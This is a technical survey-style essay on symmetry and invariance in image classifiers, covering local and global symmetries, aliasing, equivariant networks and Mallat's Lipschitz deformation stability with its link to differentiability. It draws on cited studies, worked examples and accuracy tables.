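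Averaging is a simple way to build approximately invariant functions. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, start from an arbitrary function and replace its value at x with a weighted average of its values at transformed copies of x. When the transformations form a finite group and the weights are equal, transforming x only reorders the terms, so the average is exactly invariant. When the transformations are just a set of small shifts, shifting x replaces some of the terms. For example, if a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged equally over the seven sideways shifts from −3 to +3 pixels, shifting x by one pixel replaces one of the seven terms and changes the average by at most 1/7. A shift of seven pixels replaces every term, and the bound rises to 1, the full range of the function's possible values.

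### Ranges that differ between images

Mallat warns that the range for diffeomorphisms is not known in advance, and that a deformation can preserve the class of one digit but change that of another. In the familiar case of rotation, a 0 remains a 0 at any angle, but *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) points out that a model invariant to all rotations might be unable to distinguish a 6 from a 9.

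Urbano and Romero try to learn a separate rotation limit for each image. They assume that an image x occurs in the data at angles spread evenly between −θ_x and θ_x around some central position, and they train a network to predict θ_x. Since this limit can't be determined from one image alone, they estimate it from the angles of similar images, which they find by comparing features that don't change under rotation. In one of their test sets, the digits 0 to 4 are rotated by up to 60° and the digits 5 to 9 by up to 90°.

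The limit θ_x resembles C_x, but the method uses no labels, so θ_x measures how far images are turned in the data, not how far they could be turned before the label changes. A collection of upright zeros would give θ_x = 0, even though a zero can be rotated by any angle without changing its label. Also, all rotated copies of an image share one θ_x, whereas C_x shrinks as a copy approaches the angle at which its label changes.

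### Directions common to all images

A feature map that flattens the sets on which f is constant must fit the directions of those sets. Images have too few close labelled neighbours for us to find these directions by checking which changes preserve the label.

In *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026) carry out a plan of this kind on synthetic data. They observe several smooth functions at sample points and estimate the matrix of their derivatives at a chosen point by fitting a polynomial to the samples, weighted for that point. None of the functions changes in the directions that this matrix sends to zero. A single function rules out only one direction, its gradient, so narrowing down the symmetries takes several functions.

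For photographs, the fit would be infeasible without further assumptions. Even a linear fit has 150,529 unknowns, a slope for each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet crop plus a constant, so it needs at least that many labelled neighbours around a single photograph. This is more than a tenth of the training set.

Mallat therefore looks for directions common to all images. The hypothesis "a shift by one pixel preserves the label" has no unknown slopes, and it can be tested on every photograph in the training set. Such a direction is common only in that the same operation applies to every image. Shifting a smooth image to the right by a small distance s changes it by about −s ∂x/∂u₁, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. They also differ when the same displacement field is applied to different images.

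A drawback is that the method misses changes that preserve the label only for some images. In Mallat's account of deep networks, later layers partly make up for this by learning further groups of transformations from the data. These groups are chosen to preserve the class and to account for much of the variation within it. Mallat compares their generators to the principal directions of a statistical analysis, and says the mathematics of this part is still open.

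Local symmetries can also lead to global ones in feature space. Suppose small warps move the features of every image approximately within one linear subspace V. If a linear classifier's weight vector is orthogonal to V, adding any vector in V to the features, however large, leaves the score unchanged, so this is an exact global symmetry of the score. Not every such vector corresponds to a warp of an actual picture. V also must not contain the direction from the 4s to the 9s, or the classifier would confuse them, so training has to use the labels to choose the projection.

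### Other meanings of "local symmetry"

In physics, a symmetry is local, or a *gauge* symmetry, if we can apply a different transformation at each point of space and time. A global symmetry applies the same transformation everywhere. The transformations need not be small, and the symmetry is exact. In this sense, a warp of any size is a "local translation", because τ(u) shifts each point by its own amount. *Geometric Deep Learning* uses "local symmetries" in a similar sense for a video whose objects move in different directions, so that no single shift explains the change from one frame to the next.

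Bhat, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AtlasD*, define local symmetry through an *atlas*, a set of overlapping regions that cover the space on which the data live. They consider functions that turn one field into another, such as today's temperatures on a surface into tomorrow's, and whose output in each region depends only on the input there. Such a function has a local symmetry if transforming the input within a region transforms the output there in the same way. In their example, heat spreads over a doughnut-shaped surface, and rotating a patch of the initial temperatures rotates the same patch of the result. The rotation can be through any angle, so "local" refers to where the transformation is applied, not to its size. They connect their definition to gauge-equivariant networks and use the symmetries they discover to build such networks.

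A picture can also have symmetric parts, such as a wheel that looks the same after a turn by one spoke. This symmetry is a property of the picture, not of the labelling function. Turning the wheel gives the same image, so every f keeps its value. A local symmetry in Mallat's sense usually changes the image but not its label.

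## Why global symmetries rarely hold for natural images

A global symmetry must preserve the label of every admissible image, so a single exception rules it out. Mallat writes that such symmetries are "usually hard to find" and turns to local ones. In photographs and handwriting, some obstacles to global symmetry come from what the picture means, and others from the edge of the frame, the pixel grid or the way people take pictures.

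### Labels that change

A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a mirrored b is a d. Some characters keep their labels, such as a 0 after a half-turn or an o after mirroring.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify symmetry constraints separately for each pair of an image and a transformation. When a network must give an image and its transformed copy the same label, the constraint is *correct* for that pair if the transformed image occurs in the data with the same label, *incorrect* if it occurs with a different label, and *extrinsic* if it does not occur. For a half-turn, the constraint is correct for a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because people don't write 4s upside down.

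Training cannot remove the error caused by an incorrect constraint. An exactly invariant network gives every image in an orbit the same label, so it can at best choose the most common label in that orbit and misclassify the rest. Suppose that every 6 becomes a valid 9 when rotated by 180°, and that each digit makes up a tenth of the data. The network then misclassifies at least half of the 6s and 9s, which together make up a fifth of the data, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

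To test this, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, and a second one built to be invariant to the eight symmetries of a square (the quarter-turns, with or without a mirror flip). The table gives each network's accuracy in percent for some of the digits.

| Digit | Printed, ordinary network | Printed, invariant network | Handwritten, ordinary network | Handwritten, invariant network |
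|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| All ten digits | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 |

On printed digits, the invariant network does slightly better than the 90% limit, probably because in some fonts a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6. In handwriting, the 6s and 9s lose much less accuracy, but the 2s lose almost seven points because a 2 flipped top to bottom can look like a 5.

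Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, instead treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that only look similar, so a rotated 6 is still a 6 and the asymmetry lies only in which orientations occur. The results on handwritten digits fit this interpretation fairly well, since the invariant network still tells most 6s from most 9s. This interpretation cannot work for a font in which a rotated 6 is identical to a 9, because the same image would need two labels.

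The table also shows that the tolerated range depends on content. The same constraint helps with the 8s, ruins the printed 6s, and hurts 2s only when they are handwritten. The same is true of deformations. Stretching the top left of an n upwards gives an h, but stretching an h the same way gives a taller h. A bound on deformation size that is safe for every image can be no larger than the smallest local range, so it would exclude many changes that most images tolerate.

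### The edge of the frame

A shift loses nothing on an unbounded plane, but a photograph has edges. If a 224×224-pixel picture moves 50 pixels right and 50 down, about 40% of its content leaves the frame, and the space that opens at the top and left must be filled. A real camera would record new scenery there, which no operation on the old picture can supply.

When an image is shifted, software usually fills the gap at the edge with black or with a reflection of the adjacent content. Neither makes the shift invertible. After an image is shifted 50 pixels right and then 50 pixels back, a 50-pixel strip along the right edge no longer shows its original content. Such a shift therefore doesn't meet the definition of a global symmetry, even if it preserves the image's label.

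Shifts become invertible again if content that leaves the image on one side returns on the other. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) do this in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* to avoid black borders in their tests. They tile copies of the image into a mosaic, shift the mosaic and cut out its centre. These shifts form a group, but a shift by half the image's width cuts a centred object in two and puts the halves at opposite sides.

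A large shift can move an object out of the image altogether. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, point out that global equivariance covers translations by 75% of an image, which is not necessarily desirable. Unless the image wraps around, only a quarter of the original content survives such a shift. A small cat in the middle would be gone, so the correct answer to "is there a cat?" would change.

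Borders also affect the layers inside a network. At the edge of the picture, a filter three pixels wide extends one pixel past the border, where most networks put a zero. Each layer uses the previous layer's output, so the border's influence moves inwards by one pixel per layer. After ten such layers, every output within ten pixels of the edge can depend on where the frame lies.

### The pixel grid

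Even away from the borders, convolution on a pixel grid is exactly equivariant only to shifts by whole pixels. Many networks lose part of that too, because they *subsample*: to save computation, they keep only every second value of a layer's output along each axis. Take a long one-dimensional signal that alternates between 1 and 0:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

Subsampling the signal 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 by keeping every other value, starting with the first, gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one pixel, it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and subsampling gives 0, 0, 0, 0. No shift turns a row of ones into a row of zeros, so subsampling is not equivariant to a one-pixel shift. It is equivariant to a two-pixel shift, which moves the subsampled signal by one place.

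The cause is *aliasing*. A grid can represent a wave only if the wave's period is at least two grid steps, and a wave with a shorter period looks like one with a longer period. After subsampling, a grid step is two pixels, so the shortest period the grid can represent is four pixels. The alternating signal has a period of two pixels, so it shows up as a constant.

A wave with a period of 8/3 pixels is also too fine for the coarse grid, on which it looks like a wave with a period of 8 pixels. If the fine wave slides slowly to the right, the apparent wave slides to the *left*, three times as fast. The same effect in time makes wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

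Gruver and colleagues derive how much equivariance this costs. Suppose an image contains waves with n periods across its width, with strengths Hₙ, and that a wave of frequency n appears on the grid with frequency Alias(n). For a small horizontal shift, the squared error per unit of squared shift is

(2π)² Σ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)².

Waves that the grid can represent contribute nothing, since Alias(n) = n for them. Each of the other waves contributes more the further its apparent frequency is from its true frequency.

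Blurring before subsampling reduces the error. If we replace each value of the alternating signal with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, we get 1/2 everywhere, whether or not the signal has moved. But this also makes the stripes indistinguishable from plain grey, which is another example of the conflict between contraction and separation.

A non-linearity can cause aliasing without subsampling. Squaring a wave, for instance, doubles its frequency, which may put it above the highest frequency the grid can represent. Applying the same function to each pixel still commutes with whole-pixel shifts, so this error appears only for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, and tests that use whole-pixel shifts won't detect it.

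Pooling causes another version of the problem. *Max pooling* replaces each block of neighbouring values with the largest value in it. In the example below, each block has two values, and the last column shows the average of the pooled values over all positions, which many classifiers compute to become invariant to shifts.

| Shift | Signal | After max pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
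| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |

The average doubles when the bar straddles two pooling blocks, even though the bar's width is unchanged, and returns to its original value at the next pixel. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues observed this periodic pattern in a small digit classifier that ends in such an average. With pooling blocks of 2, 3 and 4 pixels, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the block size.

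### Upright, centred pictures

Making a model invariant to a transformation can be a poor choice even when the transformation preserves every label. In photographs, baseballs appear in any orientation, but coffee mugs are mostly upright. Lawrence and colleagues call it *distributional symmetry breaking* when an image and its transformed copy are not equally likely in the data.

One way to measure asymmetry is to apply a random transformation to half the images in a dataset and train a small network to tell which half an image comes from. If the data are symmetric under the transformation, the network can do no better than 50%. For quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0°, which leaves the image unchanged. On MNIST's handwritten digits the network reached 86.9%, so the digits are about as asymmetric under quarter-turns as this test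 can detect.

The effect on accuracy is clearest for ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes, which the networks receive as clouds of points. A chair on its side is still a chair, so rotation is a symmetry of the labels. But training on randomly rotated copies lowered accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%, and a network with built-in symmetry reached only 60.1%. An object's usual orientation evidently helps to identify it. When the test objects were rotated at random, the network trained without rotations fell to 16.9%, while the one trained on rotated copies stayed at about 62%.

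In Wang and colleagues' terms, this is a harmful extrinsic constraint. Their smallest example has four points in space. The two points of one class lie above a horizontal plane and the two of the other class lie below it, so a linear classifier can separate the classes by height. Seen from above, the points form a square with each class at opposite corners. A classifier that must ignore whether a point is above or below the plane has only this view, in which no straight line separates the classes. The points' mirror images across the plane never occur in the data, but the constraint still removes the one useful coordinate.

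The loss is much smaller for photographs. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built the eight symmetries of a square into vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. They trained two versions on ImageNet. One is invariant to all eight symmetries. The other, a hybrid, preserves the symmetries in the first half of its layers and can use orientation in the second half, a simple form of *relaxed* equivariance. At the largest size, the invariant version reached 84.7% accuracy and the hybrid 85.0%; at the next size down, they reached 84.0% and 84.5%. Nordström and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet's photographs being upright. On randomly turned test images, the large hybrid lost 13.4 points, while the invariant version lost none.

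The hybrid design makes sense if small parts of a picture are more symmetric than the whole. Edges and corners occur at every angle, whereas houses rarely appear upside down. Lawrence and colleagues found such a difference in ModelNet40. Their test detected rotation of whole objects 96.6% of the time, but rotation of pieces of 10 neighbouring points only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

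Position also carries information, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Standard networks can use this information. Vision transformers add a learned position code to each patch, and Nordström and colleagues keep this code, so their networks respect rotations and reflections but not translations. The older convolutional network VGG-16 ends in dense layers, which have a separate weight for each feature at each position.

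It is less clear how much a network gains from using absolute position. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced most of VGG-16's dense layers with an average over positions and tested both versions on shifted photographs from 160 ImageNet classes. Mean accuracy over all shifts was 64% for the original and 66.4% for the modified network. Adding back the average accuracy lost to shifting gives roughly 72–73% for both on unshifted photographs. Absolute position therefore seems to have contributed very little, even when the photographs were centred.

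### Tasks that need the transformation

A classifier can discard a cat's position, but a system that draws a box around the cat needs it. Such tasks require equivariance rather than invariance, even if every other condition holds.

Segmentation, which assigns a class to each part of a picture, shows a mild version of this. Nordström and colleagues also trained their networks without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to the features of each patch. On the ADE20K dataset, the largest ordinary network scored 34.7 on the standard overlap measure, the invariant one 33.9 and the hybrid 35.1. On a second dataset, VOC2012, all three scored almost the same. All three networks keep each patch's place in the grid, so the invariant one loses only the orientation of each patch's contents.

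Equivariance can also be wrong for a task. Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A mirror-equivariant network must mirror its action when the scene is mirrored, but the red cube must still go left. The researchers mixed this task with a stacking task for which mirroring is harmless. If a fraction c of the episodes is stacking, the constraint limits the success rate to 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

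In a variation, different shades of grey marked the two sides of the workspace, so the data never contained a mirrored scene. The constrained network could now in principle solve the task, but only by learning which shades belong to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network that could tell left from right directly.

### When an inexact symmetry still helps

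These failures don't make approximate symmetries useless. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) gave networks two pictures of three toy ducks. The whole group was turned by one of eight angles in the second picture, and the network had to name the angle. With the camera directly overhead, turning both pictures together doesn't affect the answer, so invariance to rotation is correct. With the camera at the side, turning the picture is not the same as turning the ducks. It produces tilted views that never occur in the data, which makes the constraint extrinsic.

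The invariant network still outperformed an ordinary one with a similar number of parameters, both with the tilted camera and under every other extrinsic disturbance in the main comparison. Its lead was largest when there were few training images. The ordinary network performed nearly as well when rotated copies of the training images were added, a form of *data augmentation*.

The result was different when they made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the direction of the turn in the label whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. Reversal does not change two of the eight angles, 0° and 180°. For the other six, rotating the scene switches between the two labels, so an invariant network can be right only half the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most 2/8 + (6/8)(1/2) = 62.5%. Its measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

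Lawrence and colleagues give a linear model in which the benefit of training on transformed copies depends on the number of samples. Each sample has d coordinates, the correct answer depends only on an invariant part with d₀ dimensions, and the noise has variance σ². With n > d + 1 samples, ordinary least squares has an expected error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). Training on all transformed copies replaces d with d₀ in this formula. With n = 100, d = 50 and d₀ = 10, the error falls from 1.02σ² to 0.11σ², even if the data are not symmetric.

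When there are more coordinates than samples, augmentation can increase the error if a coordinate that the transformation changes is strongly correlated with one that it leaves alone. The first coordinate is then a useful clue, as orientation is for chairs, and augmentation removes it. Asymmetry in the data does not always make augmentation harmful, however. The same work found that rotation was easy to detect in two collections of molecules, but augmentation usually helped or made little difference, apparently because a molecule's orientation in the files had little to do with the properties to be predicted.

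Augmentation also suits local symmetries because it can be limited to a chosen range. Training on digits rotated by up to 15° encourages a network to ignore small rotations without teaching it to confuse a 6 with a 9. Exact invariance can't be limited to small rotations, because repeated small rotations add up to large ones.

When a symmetry does hold over its whole range, networks can often learn it. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on photographs, on MNIST digits rotated by all angles. Its error was 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed for rotation.

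### Built-in symmetry in large networks

If large networks can learn symmetries from data, building them in might stop being useful. For photographs, the best tests of this so far use mirroring and quarter-turns. On a square grid, these move every pixel exactly onto another one and lose nothing at the edge, so they avoid two of the obstacles above. Mirroring is especially close to a global symmetry, since a mirrored butterfly belongs to the same species and photographs rarely favour one side.

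In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) built mirror symmetry into several kinds of network. Half the features stay the same when the image is mirrored, and the other half change sign. A linear layer that mixed the two halves would break this rule, so the weights between them must be zero, which removes half the layer's weights and arithmetic.

The table below combines their results with those of Nordström and colleagues for vision transformers on ImageNet (accuracy in percent). "Hybrid" again means that only the first half of the layers respects the symmetry.

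| Parameters of the ordinary network | Ordinary | Mirroring, all layers | Mirroring, hybrid | Eight symmetries, invariant | Eight symmetries, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 million | 83.1 | 82.2 | 82.9 | – | 83.0 |
| 304 million | 84.2 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| 632 million | 84.6 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |

The constraint lowers accuracy in the small networks but hardly at all in the largest. Part of the loss in the small networks may have nothing to do with symmetry, because the constrained networks have fewer parameters and used training settings tuned for the ordinary ones. Differences of a few tenths of a point are also uncertain, because Bökman and colleagues trained each network only once. The reduction in computation is more certain. At the largest size, both networks with the eight symmetries need about 61% as much arithmetic as the ordinary one.

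Having fewer weights does not fully explain the good results. Nordström and colleagues trained a version of the smallest hybrid with the same pattern of zero weights but a first layer that broke the symmetry. It reached 82.4%, compared with 83.0% for the proper hybrid.

Equivariant networks have been tested over a wider range of computing budgets outside images, on problems whose symmetries are exact. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues predicted the motion of colliding solid objects. With augmentation and long enough training, a non-equivariant network matched the equivariant one in data efficiency, but the equivariant network performed better at every computing budget they tried, over a thousandfold range. They measured budgets in theoretical arithmetic operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time.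 *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that the advantage of equivariant networks in predicting forces between atoms grew with scale.

For the ducks, built-in symmetry mattered most when data were scarce, as is usually expected, but the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes some recent results that differ. Networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew, but augmentation could give better accuracy on small datasets. The tutorial calls for more side-by-side comparisons. For photographs, these would need datasets larger than ImageNet, which Bökman and colleagues did not have the resources to use.

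## The Lipschitz condition and what it means to linearise a deformation

Exact invariance suits mirroring and quarter-turns, but it is too strong for deformations. As Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out, features that ignored every deformation could not tell a one from a seven. A weaker requirement is that small deformations move the features only a little. In Mallat's 2016 version, there must be a constant C such that

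‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C (2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞) ‖x‖

for every image x and every deformation τ. This is a Lipschitz condition in which the deformation size replaces the pixel distance between the two images. For example, with 2^J = 16, a 2-pixel shift has size 0.125. If C = 1, it can move the features by at most an eighth of the image's norm, whatever the image shows.

### One constant for all images

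The order of the quantifiers matters. We have to choose C once, and the same C must then work for all images and all deformations. The inequality would be much easier to satisfy if each image could have its own constant.

A Gaussian bump shows the difference. Let x(u) = exp(−|u|²/(2σ²)), a round blob of width σ, and let Φ be the identity map, so that the features are the image itself. A shift by s pixels then changes the features by

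‖g.x − x‖ = ‖x‖ √(2 − 2 exp(−s²/(4σ²))).

A one-pixel shift changes a bump of width 8 by 0.088‖x‖ and a bump of width 0.5 by 1.12‖x‖. A shift of s pixels never changes a bump of width σ by more than s‖x‖/(σ√2), and the change is close to that bound for small s. Each bump therefore satisfies the condition for shifts with its own constant, 2^J/(σ√2). With 2^J = 16, this constant is 1.4 at width 8, 23 at width 0.5 and 226 at width 0.05. It grows without limit as the bump narrows, so no single C works for all bumps and the identity map fails the condition.

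In his 2012 paper, Mallat lets C depend on the region of the plane that contains the images, but not on the particular image. The factor ‖x‖ only accounts for contrast. If doubling an image's contrast doubles its features, both sides of the inequality double.

### From a bound to a derivative

The condition limits how far the features move, but a classifier also benefits if they move in a straight line. Mallat uses a theorem about derivatives to derive this straight-line movement from the condition.

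The condition compares the features of a shifted image only with those of the unshifted one. Because C is the same for all images, the condition also applies to an image x that has already shifted by s, so a further shift by h moves the features by at most C 2^(−J)|h|‖x‖. The features of x are therefore a Lipschitz function of the shift everywhere, not just near zero. The same argument works for warps whose displacement fields have bounded second derivatives, because we can get from one warp to a neighbouring one by slightly warping the already warped image.

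A Lipschitz function can have kinks, as |t| does at t = 0, but it can't have them everywhere. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz map between finite-dimensional spaces has a derivative at almost every point, which means that the exceptions have total volume zero. *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) extends the theorem to maps into any space with the *Radon–Nikodym property*. In such a space, every Lipschitz curve has a derivative at almost every time. The proof applies this property along one line at a time, then uses smoothing to show that the directional derivative depends linearly on the direction.

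Hilbert spaces have the property, including the spaces of images and feature vectors with the L2 norm. Spaces with other norms can lack it. The earlier example of a black-and-white edge sliding across a square shows how. When the edge slides by s, the image moves a distance of √s in the L2 norm, so the motion is not Lipschitz. In the L1 norm, which integrates the absolute difference between the images, the distance is s. The motion is then Lipschitz, but it still has no derivative at any position. The monograph uses an interval of growing length in the same way to prove that L1 lacks the property.

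Where the derivative D exists, a small deformation has approximately the effect

Φ(L_τ x) ≈ Φ(x) + Dτ,

where D is linear, so doubling the displacement field doubles the change in the features, and adding two fields adds their changes. This is what it means to *linearise* deformations. The features of the slightly deformed copies of x lie close to a flat set through Φ(x), even if the copies themselves lie on a strongly curved surface in pixel space.

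### How far the linear approximation holds

For the identity map, the derivative of a horizontal shift is minus the horizontal slope of the image, so the linear approximation to the shifted image is x − s ∂x/∂u₁. The table compares this approximation with the true shifted image for the bump of width 8, with all distances in units of ‖x‖.

| Shift, in pixels | True distance from x | Distance predicted by the linear approximation | Distance between the approximation and the true image |
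|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.106 |
| 8 | 0.665 | 0.707 | 0.404 |
| 16 | 1.124 | 1.414 | 1.339 |

The distance grows almost linearly up to a shift of about 8 pixels, the bump's width, where the linear prediction is 6% too high. The direction of the motion changes sooner, so the linear approximation misses the true image by 15% of the distance travelled at 2 pixels and by 61% at 8 pixels. An experiment that measures only distances can therefore make a feature map look more linear than it is.

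These formulas depend only on the ratio s/σ. A bump of width 0.5 shifted by one pixel therefore behaves like the bump of width 8 shifted by 16 pixels, where the linear approximation is further from the true image than the unshifted image is.

The differentiability theorem doesn't bound the range over which the approximation holds. Suppose one of the features is |h − h₀|, where h is the horizontal position of the bump's centre and h₀ is a fixed position. This feature never changes by more than the length of the shift. If the bump starts 0.1 pixels to the left of h₀, the derivative exists, but it has the wrong sign once the bump passes h₀. The constant C limits only how fast the features change, so controlling how soon they change direction requires more information about Φ, such as the first-order expansion that Mallat proved separately for the scattering transform.

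### Kinks at the identity

A feature that is differentiable almost everywhere may also lack a derivative at the undeformed image, where we need one. For example, |h − h₀| has no derivative when the bump is at h₀. A bump in a random position has probability zero of being there, but people centre digits and photographs, so h₀ could be the most common position in a dataset.

On a pixel grid, even the map from shifts to images can have a kink at the identity. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, analyse bilinear interpolation, a common way for software to fill in values between pixels. Along one axis, the value at a distance t of less than one pixel from pixel p satisfies

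x(p + t) − x(p) = ½ t [x(p+1) − x(p−1)] + ½ |t| [x(p+1) − 2x(p) + x(p−1)].

For a white pixel of value 1 between two black pixels of value 0, the first bracket is 0 and the second is −2. The value therefore drops to 1 − |t| whether the image shifts left or right, so it is not linear in t. Where the intensity changes steadily from pixel to pixel, the second bracket is close to zero and the kink at t = 0 is negligible.

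Kinks also mean that one can't predict the combined effect of two transformations by adding their separate effects. For example, suppose a shift moves the point from which the white pixel takes its value to the right by 0.1 pixels, and a rotation moves it to the left by 0.1 pixels. Each alone would dim the pixel by 0.1, but together they leave it unchanged.

Bounja and Sakat tested how much this matters for trained classifiers. They predicted how the *margin*, the predicted class's score minus a competing class's score, changes when an image shifts and rotates at once. Treating the kinks jointly instead of one transformation at a time reduced the typical error by 40% on CIFAR-10 and by 43% on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. The gain was smaller when they predicted whether the network's top class would change. Over 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs, the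 share of wrong predictions fell from 11.97% to 10.23%. Measuring the slope numerically in each combined direction gave 10.00%, but took more computation. The kinks at different pixels can partly cancel in the margin, because the network weights some pixels positively and others negatively.

### Infinitely many directions

A shift has two coordinates, so by Rademacher's theorem the shifts at which a Lipschitz function is not differentiable form a set of area zero in the plane. Displacement fields form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no useful notion of volume because any translation-invariant measure on it is either zero everywhere or infinite on every open set.

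In such spaces, mathematicians use a different definition of a negligible set. They call a set *Haar null* if some probability measure assigns zero to it and to every translated copy of it. *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* credits Aronszajn, Christensen and Mankiewicz with independent proofs that a Lipschitz map into a space with the Radon–Nikodym property has a derivative at every point outside a Haar null set. The map's domain must be separable, meaning that some countable set of its members comes arbitrarily close to all of them. The fields that have continuous second derivatives and vanish outside a fixed frame form a separable space, but the space of all bounded smooth fields on the whole plane is not separable. A single point is always Haar null, so this theorem does not rule out a kink at the identity either.

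The derivative in this theorem is also a weak one, a *Gâteaux* derivative, which gives the correct slope in each direction separately. If we fix a field τ and apply the deformation tτ, the approximation becomes accurate as t shrinks, but how small t must be can depend on τ. A *Fréchet* derivative requires the approximation to be accurate in all directions at once, for every deformation below a certain size. The two are equivalent for Lipschitz maps on finite-dimensional spaces. Lindenstrauss and Preiss explain in *On Fréchet differentiability of Lipschitz maps between Banach spaces* that in infinite dimensions, Fréchet derivatives are much harder to obtain, and only they provide a true local linear approximation.

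Their standard counterexample is the map that replaces every entry of an infinite, square-summable sequence by its absolute value:

(x₁, x₂, …) → (|x₁|, |x₂|, …).

This map never increases distances, but it is nowhere Fréchet differentiable. In a sequence with no zero entries, the entries must still shrink towards zero, so one of them might be 0.001. Changing that entry by −0.002 leaves its absolute value the same, whereas the derivative would give a change of −0.002, so the error is as large as the change itself. Since some entries are arbitrarily small, the same failure occurs for arbitrarily small changes.

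The scattering transform applies this operation, the modulus, to its wavelet coefficients. It also averages the results, so the counterexample does not prove that the transform lacks a Fréchet derivative. But it does show a gap in the general argument. Mallat's 2016 paper deduces only a Gâteaux derivative, then states that the linear approximation is close whenever the deformation is small. The Lipschitz condition is not enough to guarantee this uniformly over all deformations.

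One can avoid this problem by allowing only a finite number of displacement patterns, such as the waves with 578 coefficients discussed earlier. The approximation then holds uniformly wherever the derivative exists, though perhaps only for extremely small deformations.

### What a linear classifier can ignore

A linear classifier's score is unaffected by movement within a linear space if its weight vector w is orthogonal to that space. Here the space is V_x, which contains every change Dτ in the features of x. If w is orthogonal to V_x, a deformation of x changes the score only through the error of the linear approximation.

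If the weight vector is the bump image x itself, the score measures how well an input matches x. Shifting an image does not change its norm, so x is orthogonal to its own derivative under shifts, and the score has no first-order change. For the bump of width 8, a one-pixel shift lowers the score by only 0.4%, although it moves the image by almost 9% of its norm. An 8-pixel shift lowers the score by 22%. For the bump of width 0.5, a one-pixel shift lowers it by 63%.

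A classifier has to work for many images, and V_x can be different for each. With 578 displacement parameters and 1,000 training images, there could be 578,000 directions to avoid. If these fill the feature space, the only weight vector orthogonal to all of them is zero. The method can only work if the spaces V_x overlap a lot or if most of the movement is in a few directions, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee either.

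Early scattering classifiers relied on such an overlap within each class. The classifier in *Classification with Scattering Operators* (2010) computes each class's average feature vector and uses principal component analysis to find the d directions in which that class's training examples vary most. It then assigns a new image to the class whose average is nearest, ignoring differences along that class's d directions. In *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011), Bruna and Mallat also model each class as a flat, low-dimensional set in feature space, and argue that this should work because scattering linearises deformations.

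However, the principal directions include every kind of variation in the class, such as differences in pen thickness or contrast, so high accuracy alone would not show that the deformations had become linear. Since some deformations also distinguish classes, *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) lets the final supervised classifier either remove a linearised deformation or use it.

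### The size of C and the need for separation

A feature map that sends every image to the same vector satisfies the condition with C = 0, but it is useless for recognition. Even for a useful map, the value of C means little unless it is compared with the distance between classes. Dividing all features by 1,000 divides C by 1,000, but a linear classifier can undo the change by multiplying its weights by 1,000.

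Suppose that Φ also satisfies the margin condition, so that images with different labels have features at least ε apart. If a deformation turns x into an admissible image with a different label, then

ε ≤ ‖Φ(L_τ x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C (deformation size) ‖x‖.

Any deformation smaller than ε/(C‖x‖) therefore preserves the label. The two conditions together, but neither alone, imply that small deformations are local symmetries and give a lower bound on the local range of each image.

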